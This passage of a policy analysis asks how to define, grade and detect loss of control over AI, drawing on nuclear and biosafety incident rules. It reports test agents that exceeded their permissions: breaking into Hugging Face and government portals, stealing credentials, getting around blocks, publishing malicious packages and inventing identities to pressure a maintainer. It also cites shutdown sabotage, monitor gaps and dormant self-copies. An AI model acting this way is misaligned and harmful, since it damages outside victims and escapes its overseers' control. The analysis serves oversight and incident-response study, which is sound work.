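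$$\text{severity} = \text{persistence} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10} C}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}.$$

Human extinction is priced at $5.5 \times 10^{14}$ ($550 trillion) and scores 100. The $1.4 billion threshold scores 62. Every scenario has to lie on the chart's diagonal because both axes show the same measurement.

The severity of an AI failure and its persistence can vary independently. Suppose one failure costs $1.4 billion in a single day before somebody switches it off, and another costs $1 million a day for 1,400 days because nobody can find every copy of the program. Both would score 62 on both axes. An agent that had copied itself onto thousands of computers and then did nothing would barely score, although nobody could remove it. An official deciding whether to call in help would mostly need to know which of these cases they faced.

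Stix and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote, where they call the two measures "quasi-equivalent" for the scenarios they plotted. They argue, citing evidence, that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more. Duration can therefore help predict cost, but a high cost doesn't show that a disaster was long, since a short one that hits many people can also cost a lot. A rough estimate of how long each scenario would take to stop, even to the nearest month or year, would have given the chart an independent second axis.

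#### Where to draw the line

All 12 scenarios cost more than $1.4 billion, so the researchers infer that "loss of control" does not cover smaller events, including anything that had happened with AI by 2025. In support of this inference, the second filter was not biased against small events, since many of them would have met the Hawley-Blumenthal definition.

But people who write detailed scenarios about future AI mostly write about disasters rather than minor failures. The researchers also chose works about the implications of future AI progress, and the third filter removed 28 of the 40 scenarios because their outcomes were too vague to quantify. Even if the remaining 12 were a random sample, finding none below the line would be compatible with up to about 22% of such scenarios lying below it, since $(1-0.22)^{12} \approx 0.05$.

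Nothing in the scenarios supports $1.4 billion in particular either. The cheapest costs about $30 billion, more than 20 times as much, so a threshold of $100 million or $20 billion would separate them from small incidents equally well. The *Playbook*'s threshold is also much higher than the $100 million that the Department of Homeland Security used for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If an AI system carried out such an attack and did $500 million of damage, the attack would be a national-level event by the department's test but only a deviation by the *Playbook*'s.

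Stix and colleagues have a better argument about the EU Code. The Code lists loss of control among "systemic risks", which must have a significant impact on the EU market, and a deleted database has no such impact. This is a good reason to think that the Code's drafters were worried about large events. Small events may still be relevant to the Code, because a company assessing the risk of a large one would want to know about every small one. Stix and colleagues partly agree, saying that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" and that the moment when control is lost may be hard to identify. Still, they exclude deviations from what they call loss of control in the rest of the work. If a reporting rule copied their threshold, officials would learn about large events but not about the deviations that might have warned of them.

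The taxonomy is useful in a more modest way, because it gives people separate terms for a wiped database and the end of humanity. The researchers recommend that laws attach different duties to different degrees of loss of control. They also say that none of their boundaries should be taken as exact.

#### What the older rules have in common

The review of other sectors shows that no single meaning of "loss of control" is ready for AI policy to copy, which is a narrower conclusion than the one the review drew. The older rules still have something to offer, because they made the same few choices whatever words they used.

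Cars, vials and warheads are lost in different ways, so definitions that name the event inevitably differ. Their drafters all had to decide whether an event counts before anyone is hurt, and whether recovering the item cancels the duty to report the event. Some of the most relevant rules barely use the phrase "loss of control". Laboratories report a "theft, loss or release", and the US military reports a lost or stolen nuclear weapon as an "Empty Quiver". A search for definitions of "loss of control" can therefore easily miss the parts of these rules that were hardest to work out.

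The older rules can also be informative where they differ. The US rules on recovered material are stricter for pathogens than for small radioactive sources, which makes sense because only pathogens can multiply while they are missing. An AI policymaker can't copy both rules, but can ask whether a model's weights are more like a pathogen or a radioactive source. They are more like a pathogen, because anyone who has the weights can copy them.

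### Five warning levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorized constraints that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unintended outcomes. They propose watching for signs that this state is coming, as intelligence analysts would.

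They distinguish an *indicator*, a kind of behaviour that would be a warning in theory, from an *indication*, a documented case of it. Their seven indicators are:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply;
- manipulation of users or operators;
- deception;
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown;
- acquiring resources without authorization;
- goal misgeneralization, or competently pursuing a goal that only resembled the intended one during training;
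- drift, the gradual loss of safe behaviour after release.

Their example of goal misgeneralization is a program that researchers trained on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to the middle, the program ignored it and kept running to the right. Their example of self-preserving behaviour comes from experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials.

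The indications feed into a scale of five warning levels above a baseline of zero:

| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across different uses, or two or more indicators in the same system |
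| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures that fail, harm on a large scale |

The chart also has a line beyond which nobody can restore the systems to a safe state without destructive measures.

These levels work like a terrorism threat level, one of the models the think tank cites. They describe how worried people should be in general, whereas the nuclear code words classify particular incidents, so an official could not use the levels to file an incident report. But unlike the legal definitions, they don't require a choice between breaches and harm as the threshold. Breaches are enough for the lower levels, harm appears at level 4, and at level 5 the attempts to regain control have failed. A drafter who wanted reports of small breaches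 and a separate alarm for disasters could build on these levels.

The think tank declined to say which level applied in February 2026. According to its report, all seven indicators had appeared in real deployments as well as in experiments, which rules out levels 0 and 1. It is hard to narrow the answer further because the criteria for the higher levels are joined by semicolons and "and/or". For example, it is unclear whether a single agent that showed three indicators and harmed nobody would take the whole world to level 4.

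The scale also depends on people noticing the indications. Two of the seven, scheming and deception, go unnoticed when they succeed. If models became better at concealment, researchers might record fewer cases, which could lower the warning level even as the danger increased.

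## 2026: AI agents outside their test environments, and who noticed

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that AI agents had attacked outside targets during tests. In September, Australia's prime minister announced that another OpenAI agent had broken into a government website. All these agents ran without some of the safeguards that public products have, in most cases because the testers wanted to see what the models could do without them.

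### Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a weakness in software to retrieve a hidden answer. Before July, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck on these tasks looked for answers outside the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They shared what they found on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately and without internet access.

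On 11 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find solutions. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and credentials for its messaging platform. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. In a statement in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face mentioned a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first announcement that the agents also used other people's accounts on four outside services.

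The break-in did not help the agents cheat their way to higher scores. Most of them already had the right answer, but they had read a public description of the test and expected the scoring program to check how they got it. OpenAI's version made no such check.

Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion. It began containing it and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that the agents were its own. On 19 July, after the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, a security alert there flagged unusual use of credentials. OpenAI began stopping the tests and made the connection to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed from a conference talk that this happened when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

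OpenAI missed several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with some unauthorized internet access. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal server, and the security team's repairs happened to wipe the board. The leaders handling the crash did not know about the board, so the tests resumed. By 8 July, the agents had rebuilt the board.

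### Anthropic's tests

On 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. By the next day, it had found break-ins at three organizations, the earliest in April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

The tests were hacking exercises on fictional networks. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

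In the most serious incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The model then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

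Anthropic notified the organizations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had noticed nothing. The registry's automatic defences had removed the malicious package, but the removal did not alert Anthropic or Irregular to what their test was doing.

### The AI Security Institute's runs

AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. From 25 to 28 July, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

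In the worst run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, where volunteers review changes that anyone can propose. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI's general security monitoring flagged suspicious traffic on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI and another outside tester both reported such behaviour on 4 August. Some of the attempts they described had succeeded, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), although AISI said the most serious attempts by its own agents had failed.

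### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI research team asked an internal model to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried an Australian government portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The portal repeatedly blocked its requests, but the agent found a way around the blocks, according to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). It read some non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", Information Age reported in *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

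Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI found it by 12 August, during a review of old test and training runs that it began after the Hugging Face incident. It then waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff read the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, according to government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

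Marles had said that agents' visits to three other Australian government websites looked normal. By the time of a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites. It had also notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

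### The Hugging Face case under five rules

The pathogen and nuclear rules do not apply to software, so the useful comparison is with what a laboratory or an air force would have to report under those rules after an equivalent event. All five answers are unofficial interpretations.

A biological laboratory would have to report an equivalent event as a release. The sandbox corresponds most closely to a safety cabinet, OpenAI's research network to the room around it, and the network's outer edge to the walls of the building. The agents got past all three. By this test, the release happened on 26 May, when an agent first reached the internet without permission, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. An OpenAI team saw unauthorized access in late May, and a biological laboratory in the same position would have had to notify its regulator then. The notification might have achieved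 nothing, but somebody outside the team would have had to ask what the agents were doing online.

The parallel is imperfect because a bacterium has to leave the flask to infect anyone in the next town. The agents sent only commands and messages out of OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI has not reported that any copy of the model left them.

The closest nuclear code word is Broken Arrow, which means an accident that creates no risk of nuclear war. Empty Quiver does not fit, because OpenAI had its models the whole time. Negative control failed, because the agents attacked a target without an order. The equivalent would be Nucflash if the attack could have started a war, but no government was likely to mistake an intrusion at a software company for the start of a war.

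The event fits the wording of the EU Code's definition of loss of control, which covers the inability to reliably direct a model. OpenAI could still shut the models down once it knew about the event, but losing either ability is enough to meet the definition. It is doubtful whether the event was large enough to be the kind of systemic risk the Code's drafters had in mind.

The Code's duty to report incidents is separate. The theft of data and credentials probably counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, which would have given OpenAI until about 25 July to report it to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI announced its involvement publicly on 21 July. It might argue that the Code does not cover the unreleased research model that did most of the damage, and Dillingham points out in *Control Failure* that almost no law is built to deal with internal testing. But OpenAI would find it harder to argue this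 about GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack.

Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, this was not a loss of control. Nobody was controlling the agents during the attack, but stopping the test runs was a clear and fairly easy way to regain control. Nobody at OpenAI knew that this was needed.

California's SB 53 probably did not require a report either. The item on loss of control does not apply because nobody died or was injured. The item on deception comes closer to applying, because the agents forged administrator credentials on OpenAI's systems, and a regulator could call this a deceptive technique against the developer's controls. The exemption for tests designed to elicit deception might not help OpenAI, because ExploitGym tests hacking. But the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could deny that it did, though the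 denial would be awkward because the company called the incident a "warning shot" for the world.

### The other three cases

The same tests give these answers for the other cases, again as interpretations:

| Test | Anthropic's tests | AISI's runs | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select agent release | Yes: the agents reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed | Probably not: AISI had given them internet access | Probably not: the barrier was Australia's, not OpenAI's |
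| Nuclear code word | Broken Arrow | Bent Spear, a lesser incident, because the worst attempts failed | Broken Arrow, or Nucflash if Australia could have taken it for an act of war |
| EU Code's definition | Arguable: the models mostly followed the prompt | Fits the wording | Fits the wording |
| International AI Safety Report | No: the runs were easy to stop | No: staff stopped them within an hour | No: the agent kept no lasting access |
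| SB 53 | Probably not: no injury, and no sign of deceiving the developer | No: no injury, and the agent deceived outsiders | Probably not: no injury, and no sign of deceiving the developer |

The AISI agent, which invented people to deceive a stranger, is arguably the most worrying of the four. Yet a rule about barriers would miss it, because AISI had opened the barrier itself. A breach trigger for AI would have to cover agents that exceed their permissions, as this one did, as well as agents that break through barriers.

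The Nucflash entry for Australia is more plausible than it may look. When the prime minister announced the breach, one of the first questions from reporters was whether a state was behind it. He could answer because OpenAI had already admitted responsibility by email. A government that found a similar intrusion in a military network, without such an email, would have to guess.

### Test errors or loss of control?

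Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It had asked the models to break into a network and told them they were offline, so they arguably had reason to think everything they found was part of the exercise. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, also traces the breaches to misconfigured test environments. AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled what its agents did. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. On this view, the incidents fall far short of losing control of AI, because people set up some tests badly and then fixed them.

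The older nuclear and biosafety rules count breaches whatever their cause. A laboratory has to report a release whether a worker was careless or a seal failed. In 2014, anthrax left high containment at the CDC because staff wrongly believed it was dead. The flight from Minot was entirely an operational failure, and the warheads did not malfunction. The cause matters when deciding what to fix, but the breach should be reported before then.

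Anthropic's explanation also leaves some of the behaviour unexplained. In all four runs of its most serious incident, the model eventually identified the target as a real system in its written reasoning, but no run stopped for that reason. Some of AISI's agents exceeded their limits even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. The Medicare agent was not taking a hacking test. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face breach was as much a failure of alignment (the models did not pursue what their developers intended) as of security.

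The objection is stronger against larger claims. Dillingham sees the Hugging Face attack as proof of an "inability to control" AI, which goes too far because OpenAI could stop the runs once it looked. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped analyse the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It is also unclear how much AISI's agent recognized that it was dealing with real people, according to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026). A breach trigger avoids these questions, because investigators can establish that an agent was in somebody else's database without knowing what it believed.

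### How long it took to notice

| Case | Delay runs from | Delay until discovery | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The break-in on 11 July | 5 days at most; 9 days for OpenAI | The victim |
| Anthropic's tests | The earliest break-in, in April | 12 to 16 weeks | The developer |
| AISI's runs | The first unsanctioned actions, on 25 July | About 3 days | A third party (AISI, as evaluator) |
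| Medicare portal | The break-in on 18 June | Up to 8 weeks | The developer |

The detection delay also depends on the starting point. In the Hugging Face case, it was almost eight weeks if counted from the first unauthorized internet access on 26 May to the alert on 19 July. In AISI's case, the maintainer had probably challenged the malicious code before the alarm went off, but presumably didn't know that it came from a government test.

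The first of these discoveries led to the others. Hugging Face noticed an intruder, and OpenAI had to explain itself. That explanation prompted Anthropic and OpenAI to review their old records, where they found the break-ins of April and June. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed the intruder, both break-ins might still be unknown. At the October hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach on its own.

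Part of the delay came after discovery. Anthropic told its victims within three days of finding the break-ins, but OpenAI took at least four weeks to tell Australia. OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The select agent rules would not let a laboratory delay its report for that reason. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

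Australia may legally require AI companies to report misaligned behaviour. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into an OpenAI agent's breach of a government website. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that AI companies would have to report immediately when their models go rogue. Under the recommendation itself, the government would only "consider" mandatory, time-bound reports of events such as misaligned behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). No rule or start date exists yet, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted. If Parliament adopted that wording, companies would have to report misaligned behaviour even if it had not harmed anyone.

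### Counting, alarms and inspectors

Counting the copies of each model, as a laboratory takes inventory, would probably have revealed nothing wrong in any of the four cases. Anthropic found that none of its models had copied itself out, and neither OpenAI nor AISI has reported stolen weights. Even if somebody did steal a model, the original would still be in place, just as a vial of bacteria would be if a thief took only a drop.

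Developers can check *actions* instead, by comparing what each agent did with what it had permission to do. A developer that keeps full records of its test runs can replay them, which a biology laboratory can't do with its past bench work. Anthropic and OpenAI found the April and June break-ins this way. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data, in a review that reached back to November 2025.

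Spot checks would save money but miss a lot. Anthropic found six runs with break-ins among 141,006. If somebody reads a random share $x$ of the records, the chance of including at least one of those six is

$$P = 1 - (1 - x)^6,$$

which is about 6% for a 1% sample and 47% for a 10% sample. That also assumes that the reader recognizes a break-in on sight.

Alarms at a boundary worked faster, alerting Hugging Face to the intrusion and AISI to the suspicious traffic. Developers can also use a program to monitor a model's written reasoning and raise an alarm when that reasoning describes something forbidden. OpenAI had such monitors but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

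This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight, specifically for the behaviour in this incident, so the monitoring should detect it. A better test is the next incident, and there is one example so far. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI told the hearing it now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

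Somebody must also have the authority to act on an alarm. The team that saw the message board in May was in much the same position as the site director at Pirbright who knew about the drains. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rightly puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants the activity to continue, although OpenAI still decides which alerts are severe.

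Independent inspection is the least developed of the three. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the Hugging Face attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and the discovery on 19 July, so the reviewers could examine how the agents behaved but not why OpenAI took so long to notice. Anthropic and AISI also approached METR about reviews after their own incidents. In each case, the organization under review invited the reviewer, and only after the incident.

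A draft bill in the US House of Representatives would send licensed auditors to leading developers twice a year. Dillingham thinks that is not nearly often enough and wants continuous monitoring. If audits were the only way to find a breach, even perfect ones would take three months on average, and the agents needed only a few days to get through Hugging Face. But audits could still catch unsafe practices before a break-in. OpenAI was running its most capable agents on hacking tests with the monitors off, and an auditor with a checklist could have noticed that before anything got out.

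## Whether loss of control must be irreversible

OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing at Hugging Face, so the attack was not a loss of control under definitions that reserve the term for cases with no clear way to regain control. Other definitions also count losses that people can reverse.

The narrower view has influential backing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on a meeting of more than 100 participants in May, keeps the recovery condition from its 2025 edition. It says current AI systems aren't capable enough for a loss of control in this sense. Stuart Russell sat on its steering committee, but said in November that significant loss of control events were already happening. He may have changed his mind over the summer or been using the phrase in its wider sense.

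### Gravity and false alarms

People who want the definition of loss of control to include a recovery condition mostly want to reserve the term for serious failures. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. He is planning for catastrophes, which he thinks need different and more urgent treatment than other failures. His most drastic measure is to shut down power supplies, which could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so it would be out of proportion to a failure such as a wiped database.

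He also suggests that extreme events may often be easier to detect and verify than smaller ones. That is probably true of a national blackout, but responders who wait until an event is unmistakable have less time to stop it.

The other worry is false alarms. Stix and colleagues fear that if people apply the term to minor failures, others will come to dismiss loss of control as a remote and speculative threat. This is a good reason to exclude small events, but not to require that loss of control be irreversible. Their own taxonomy doesn't require this, since its middle degree consists of disasters that people can eventually contain.

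The pathogen rules suggest that false alarms arise partly from the choice of words. US laboratories reported 273 releases in 2024 without causing a panic, presumably because the word "release" doesn't sound catastrophic.

### Acting while recovery is possible

The nuclear and pathogen rules count losses that people can reverse. The guards of a US nuclear weapon have a duty to regain control of it immediately, which would make little sense if control counted as lost only once nobody could regain it. With a strict recovery condition, nothing has officially happened while responders can still succeed, and once it has happened there is little left for them to do. (The 2026 wording is less open to this objection, because "extremely costly" leaves room for a response.)

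A recovery condition also requires a judgement that the people reporting are badly placed to make. A company whose model has escaped probably knows more than anyone else about whether it can get the model back, but it also has the strongest reason to be optimistic. If it sincerely expects to regain control within a few days, it does not have to report the escape when it happens.

Recoverable losses also provide most of the evidence about what works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is hard to tell how effective today's safety practices are because there is too little incident reporting and monitoring. If researchers studied only losses that were nearly impossible to reverse, they would have no AI cases yet.

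Chin and colleagues take the widest view. They treat control as a matter of degree, so people can lose some of it to AI far less capable than a superintelligence, and they think this has long been possible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues are somewhere in the middle. Their definition depends only on what the *operator* can still do, so a loss could presumably count even if a government could still step in.

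### Three things that can be irreversible

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "irreversible", which can mean that:

1. nobody can retrieve the thing that got away;
2. nobody can stop it from spreading or doing further damage;
3. nobody can undo the harm.

The loss of the bomb off Tybee Island is so far irreversible only in the first sense, because the bomb has neither spread nor hurt anyone. The Birmingham smallpox escape was irreversible mainly in the third sense. Health officials traced and vaccinated Janet Parker's contacts, and the virus spread only to her mother, but Parker died. At Goiânia, clean-up teams recovered most of the caesium and stopped people from spreading it further, but four people died.

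The 1977 influenza was irreversible in all three senses. Nobody could collect the virus or stop it, and its descendants circulated until 2009.

In AI definitions, "regaining control" most naturally refers to the second sense. The Hugging Face attack was reversible in that sense, because ending the test runs ended the attack. But the agents had also copied private data, and although a company can cancel a stolen password, it can't be sure that a copied file will ever be private again.

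The second sense itself has two parts: stopping the AI system and stopping the harmful process it has started. Stix and colleagues combine them in their measure of persistence. Suppose an AI system helps to release an engineered virus and somebody switches the system off within a minute. Read literally, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition would exclude this event because people easily regained control of the system, even though the epidemic continues.

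### How long responders have

A simple model shows what the second kind of reversibility depends on. Suppose $N_0$ copies of something escape and multiply at rate $r$, so that after time $t$ there are

$$N(t) = N_0 e^{rt}.$$

Responders can find and remove at most $C$ copies in one sweep. To remove them all, they must act before the number of copies reaches $C$, which happens at

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(C/N_0)}{r}.$$

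If one copy escapes and the number of copies doubles every day, responders who can remove 1,000 copies have just under ten days to act. Those who can remove a million have just under 20. Making the response a thousand times larger therefore gains about as much time as discovering the escape ten days earlier. Halving the growth rate $r$ doubles the time available.

Responders who work steadily face a similar limit. If they remove $c$ copies a day, the number changes at the rate

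$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN - c,$$

and it falls only if $N$ is below $c/r$ when they start. With daily doubling ($r \approx 0.69$) and 1,000 removals a day, the tipping point is about 1,443 copies. A team that starts when there are 1,400 copies will finish in about five days. A team that starts at 1,500 will never finish unless it gets help. The number grows from 1,400 to 1,500 in less than two and a half hours, so people could look back on two identical escapes and call one contained and the other irreversible because of a slightly late start.

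A lost bomb has $r = 0$, so the number of bombs never grows and the model has no deadline for recovery. Recovery depends on whether the searchers' equipment is good enough to find the bomb, so better equipment could still make the Tybee loss reversible after more than half a century. Speed matters for other reasons, such as reaching the bomb before a thief does.

### When an escape dies out by itself

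Steady growth is a reasonable assumption once thousands of people are infected, but not for the first infection, because an infected laboratory worker may pass the disease to nobody.

Epidemiologists use *branching models* for this, in which each case independently infects a random number of people, $R$ on average. *Exploration of Superspreading Events in 2015 MERS-CoV Outbreak in Korea* describes a simple version in which people transmit a disease at a constant rate for a random length of time. The number each person infects then follows a *geometric* distribution, in which zero is the most likely number and each higher number is less likely than the one before it by the same factor.

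Let $q$ be the chance that an outbreak starting from one case dies out. This happens if every chain of infection from that case dies out too. For the geometric distribution, this gives

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + R(1-q)},$$

which has the solutions $q = 1$ and $q = 1/R$. If $R$ is above 1, the second is the right one. A single introduction dies out half the time when $R$ is 2, and 40% of the time when it is 2.5. If $R$ is 1 or less, the outbreak is certain to die out eventually.

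Many diseases spread less evenly than this. In *superspreading*, a few people cause most of the new infections and most people cause none. Researchers measure the unevenness with a dispersion number $k$, which is lower for more uneven spread and equals 1 in the geometric case. The equation becomes

$$q = \left(1 + \frac{R(1-q)}{k}\right)^{-k}.$$

From the size of early outbreaks, *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put $k$ at about 0.1 for COVID-19, which suggests that roughly 10% of cases caused 80% of the spread. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* cites an estimate of 0.16 for SARS. With $R$ fixed at 2.5 to show the effect of $k$ alone, the chances are:

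| How the disease spreads | One introduction dies out | Five separate introductions all die out |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is equally infectious | 11% | 0.001% |
| Geometric model ($k = 1$) | 40% | 1% |
| $k = 0.16$ | 79% | 32% |
| $k = 0.1$ | 86% | 47% |

Superspreading makes a single escape much more likely to die out. But because the average number of infections is the same, the outbreaks that survive tend to grow explosively at first. With enough variation, large outbreaks can occur even when $R$ is below 1, according to *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions*. An outbreak that is certain to end by itself can therefore still do great damage first.

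The estimates of $k$ are uncertain because it is hard to tell whether the last people in a recorded chain infected nobody or whether investigators missed the people they infected. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* reports a median estimate of 0.87 for SARS when those last cases are left out. At that value, a single introduction dies out about 43% of the time, which is close to the geometric model's result.

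The SARS escapes of 2003 and 2004 illustrate the role of chance. The researchers infected in Singapore and Taipei passed the virus to nobody, while the Beijing outbreak reached nine people. Nobody could have known on the day of each breach how it would end. Responders could improve the odds by isolating patients and tracing contacts, which lowers $R$, but only once somebody recognized the disease.

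### Copies that cooperate or lie dormant

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that participants in the Singapore process saw credible fears that some AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". It cites existing agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. None of the organizations behind the 2026 incidents has reported that a model copied itself out, so this is still a fear about the future. If a model did copy itself out, the growth model would give a useful first estimate, but several of its assumptions could fail.

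One is that the responders' capacity stays the same. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. If the responders' capacity shrinks at rate $a$ while the copies multiply, the deadline becomes

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(C/N_0)}{r + a}.$$

In the earlier example, responders who could initially remove 1,000 copies had just under ten days. If their capacity halves every two days, they have less than seven.

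The branching model also assumes that each chain succeeds or fails independently. Copies of an AI system could tell each other which methods had failed, making it less likely that all of them die out than the table suggests. But identical copies also share weaknesses, so one software update might stop all of them. A cloud company could also switch off thousands at once, which is not possible with a virus.

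Dormant copies are a bigger problem for a branching model, which treats an outbreak with no active cases as over. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI system that splits its weights across many household devices and leaves a small program running to monitor the news. When the program detects signs that the emergency measures are ending, it restarts the system. This is speculative, and he concedes that a model running across so many devices might be very slow. But a dormant escape isn't far-fetched, since the 1977 influenza strain had probably spent more than 20 years in a freezer before it spread.

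Responders could therefore find no active copies and wrongly believe they had regained control. The surest remedies Gruetzemacher gives are to leave the affected systems disconnected indefinitely or to replace them. If officials had to establish whether a loss was reversible before calling it a loss of control, they would need to know that no hidden copies remained.

### Grading incidents by the response they need

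A single word may be the wrong tool for events that range from a wiped database to a global shutdown. Gruetzemacher grades incidents by what people would have to do to contain them:

| Class | Containment measures |
|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, affecting at most one data centre, such as isolating a system |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on critical infrastructure, such as shutting down computing clusters or parts of a network |
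| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power |

He also distinguishes accidental losses, such as automated systems reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene, from adversarial ones, in which an AI system works against human control. For accidental losses he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. For adversarial losses he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each kept in place until people have verified that the threat is gone.

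In his scheme, containment stops the incident, *threat neutralization* ensures that it can't start again, and recovery repairs the damage from both the incident and the response. This improves on a single recovery condition because people can succeed at one of these and fail at another.

The classes don't fit his definition very well, though. Class 0 includes events that a developer can trivially stop without outside help, whereas his definition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. He labels failures with a straightforward way to regain control "sub-LOC" (for "loss of control"). The Hugging Face attack needed only a Class 0 response, but under his definition it would presumably be sub-LOC, so the dispute over whether recoverable losses count remains for Class 0 events.

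At the top of the scale, he separates losses that are extremely costly to reverse from those that are impossible to reverse, and he wants governments to make as few losses as possible impossible to reverse. They could, for example, require robots to get regular permission from systems under human control to keep running. An escape that would be irreversible in an unprepared country could then be reversible, though still at extreme cost, in one that had prepared.

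#### When to escalate

A graded scale also needs rules for moving up it. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for declaring an emergency, and they found that AI companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation. They recommended that developers write escalation protocols and practise them. Some governments have started to plan. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters and issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025.

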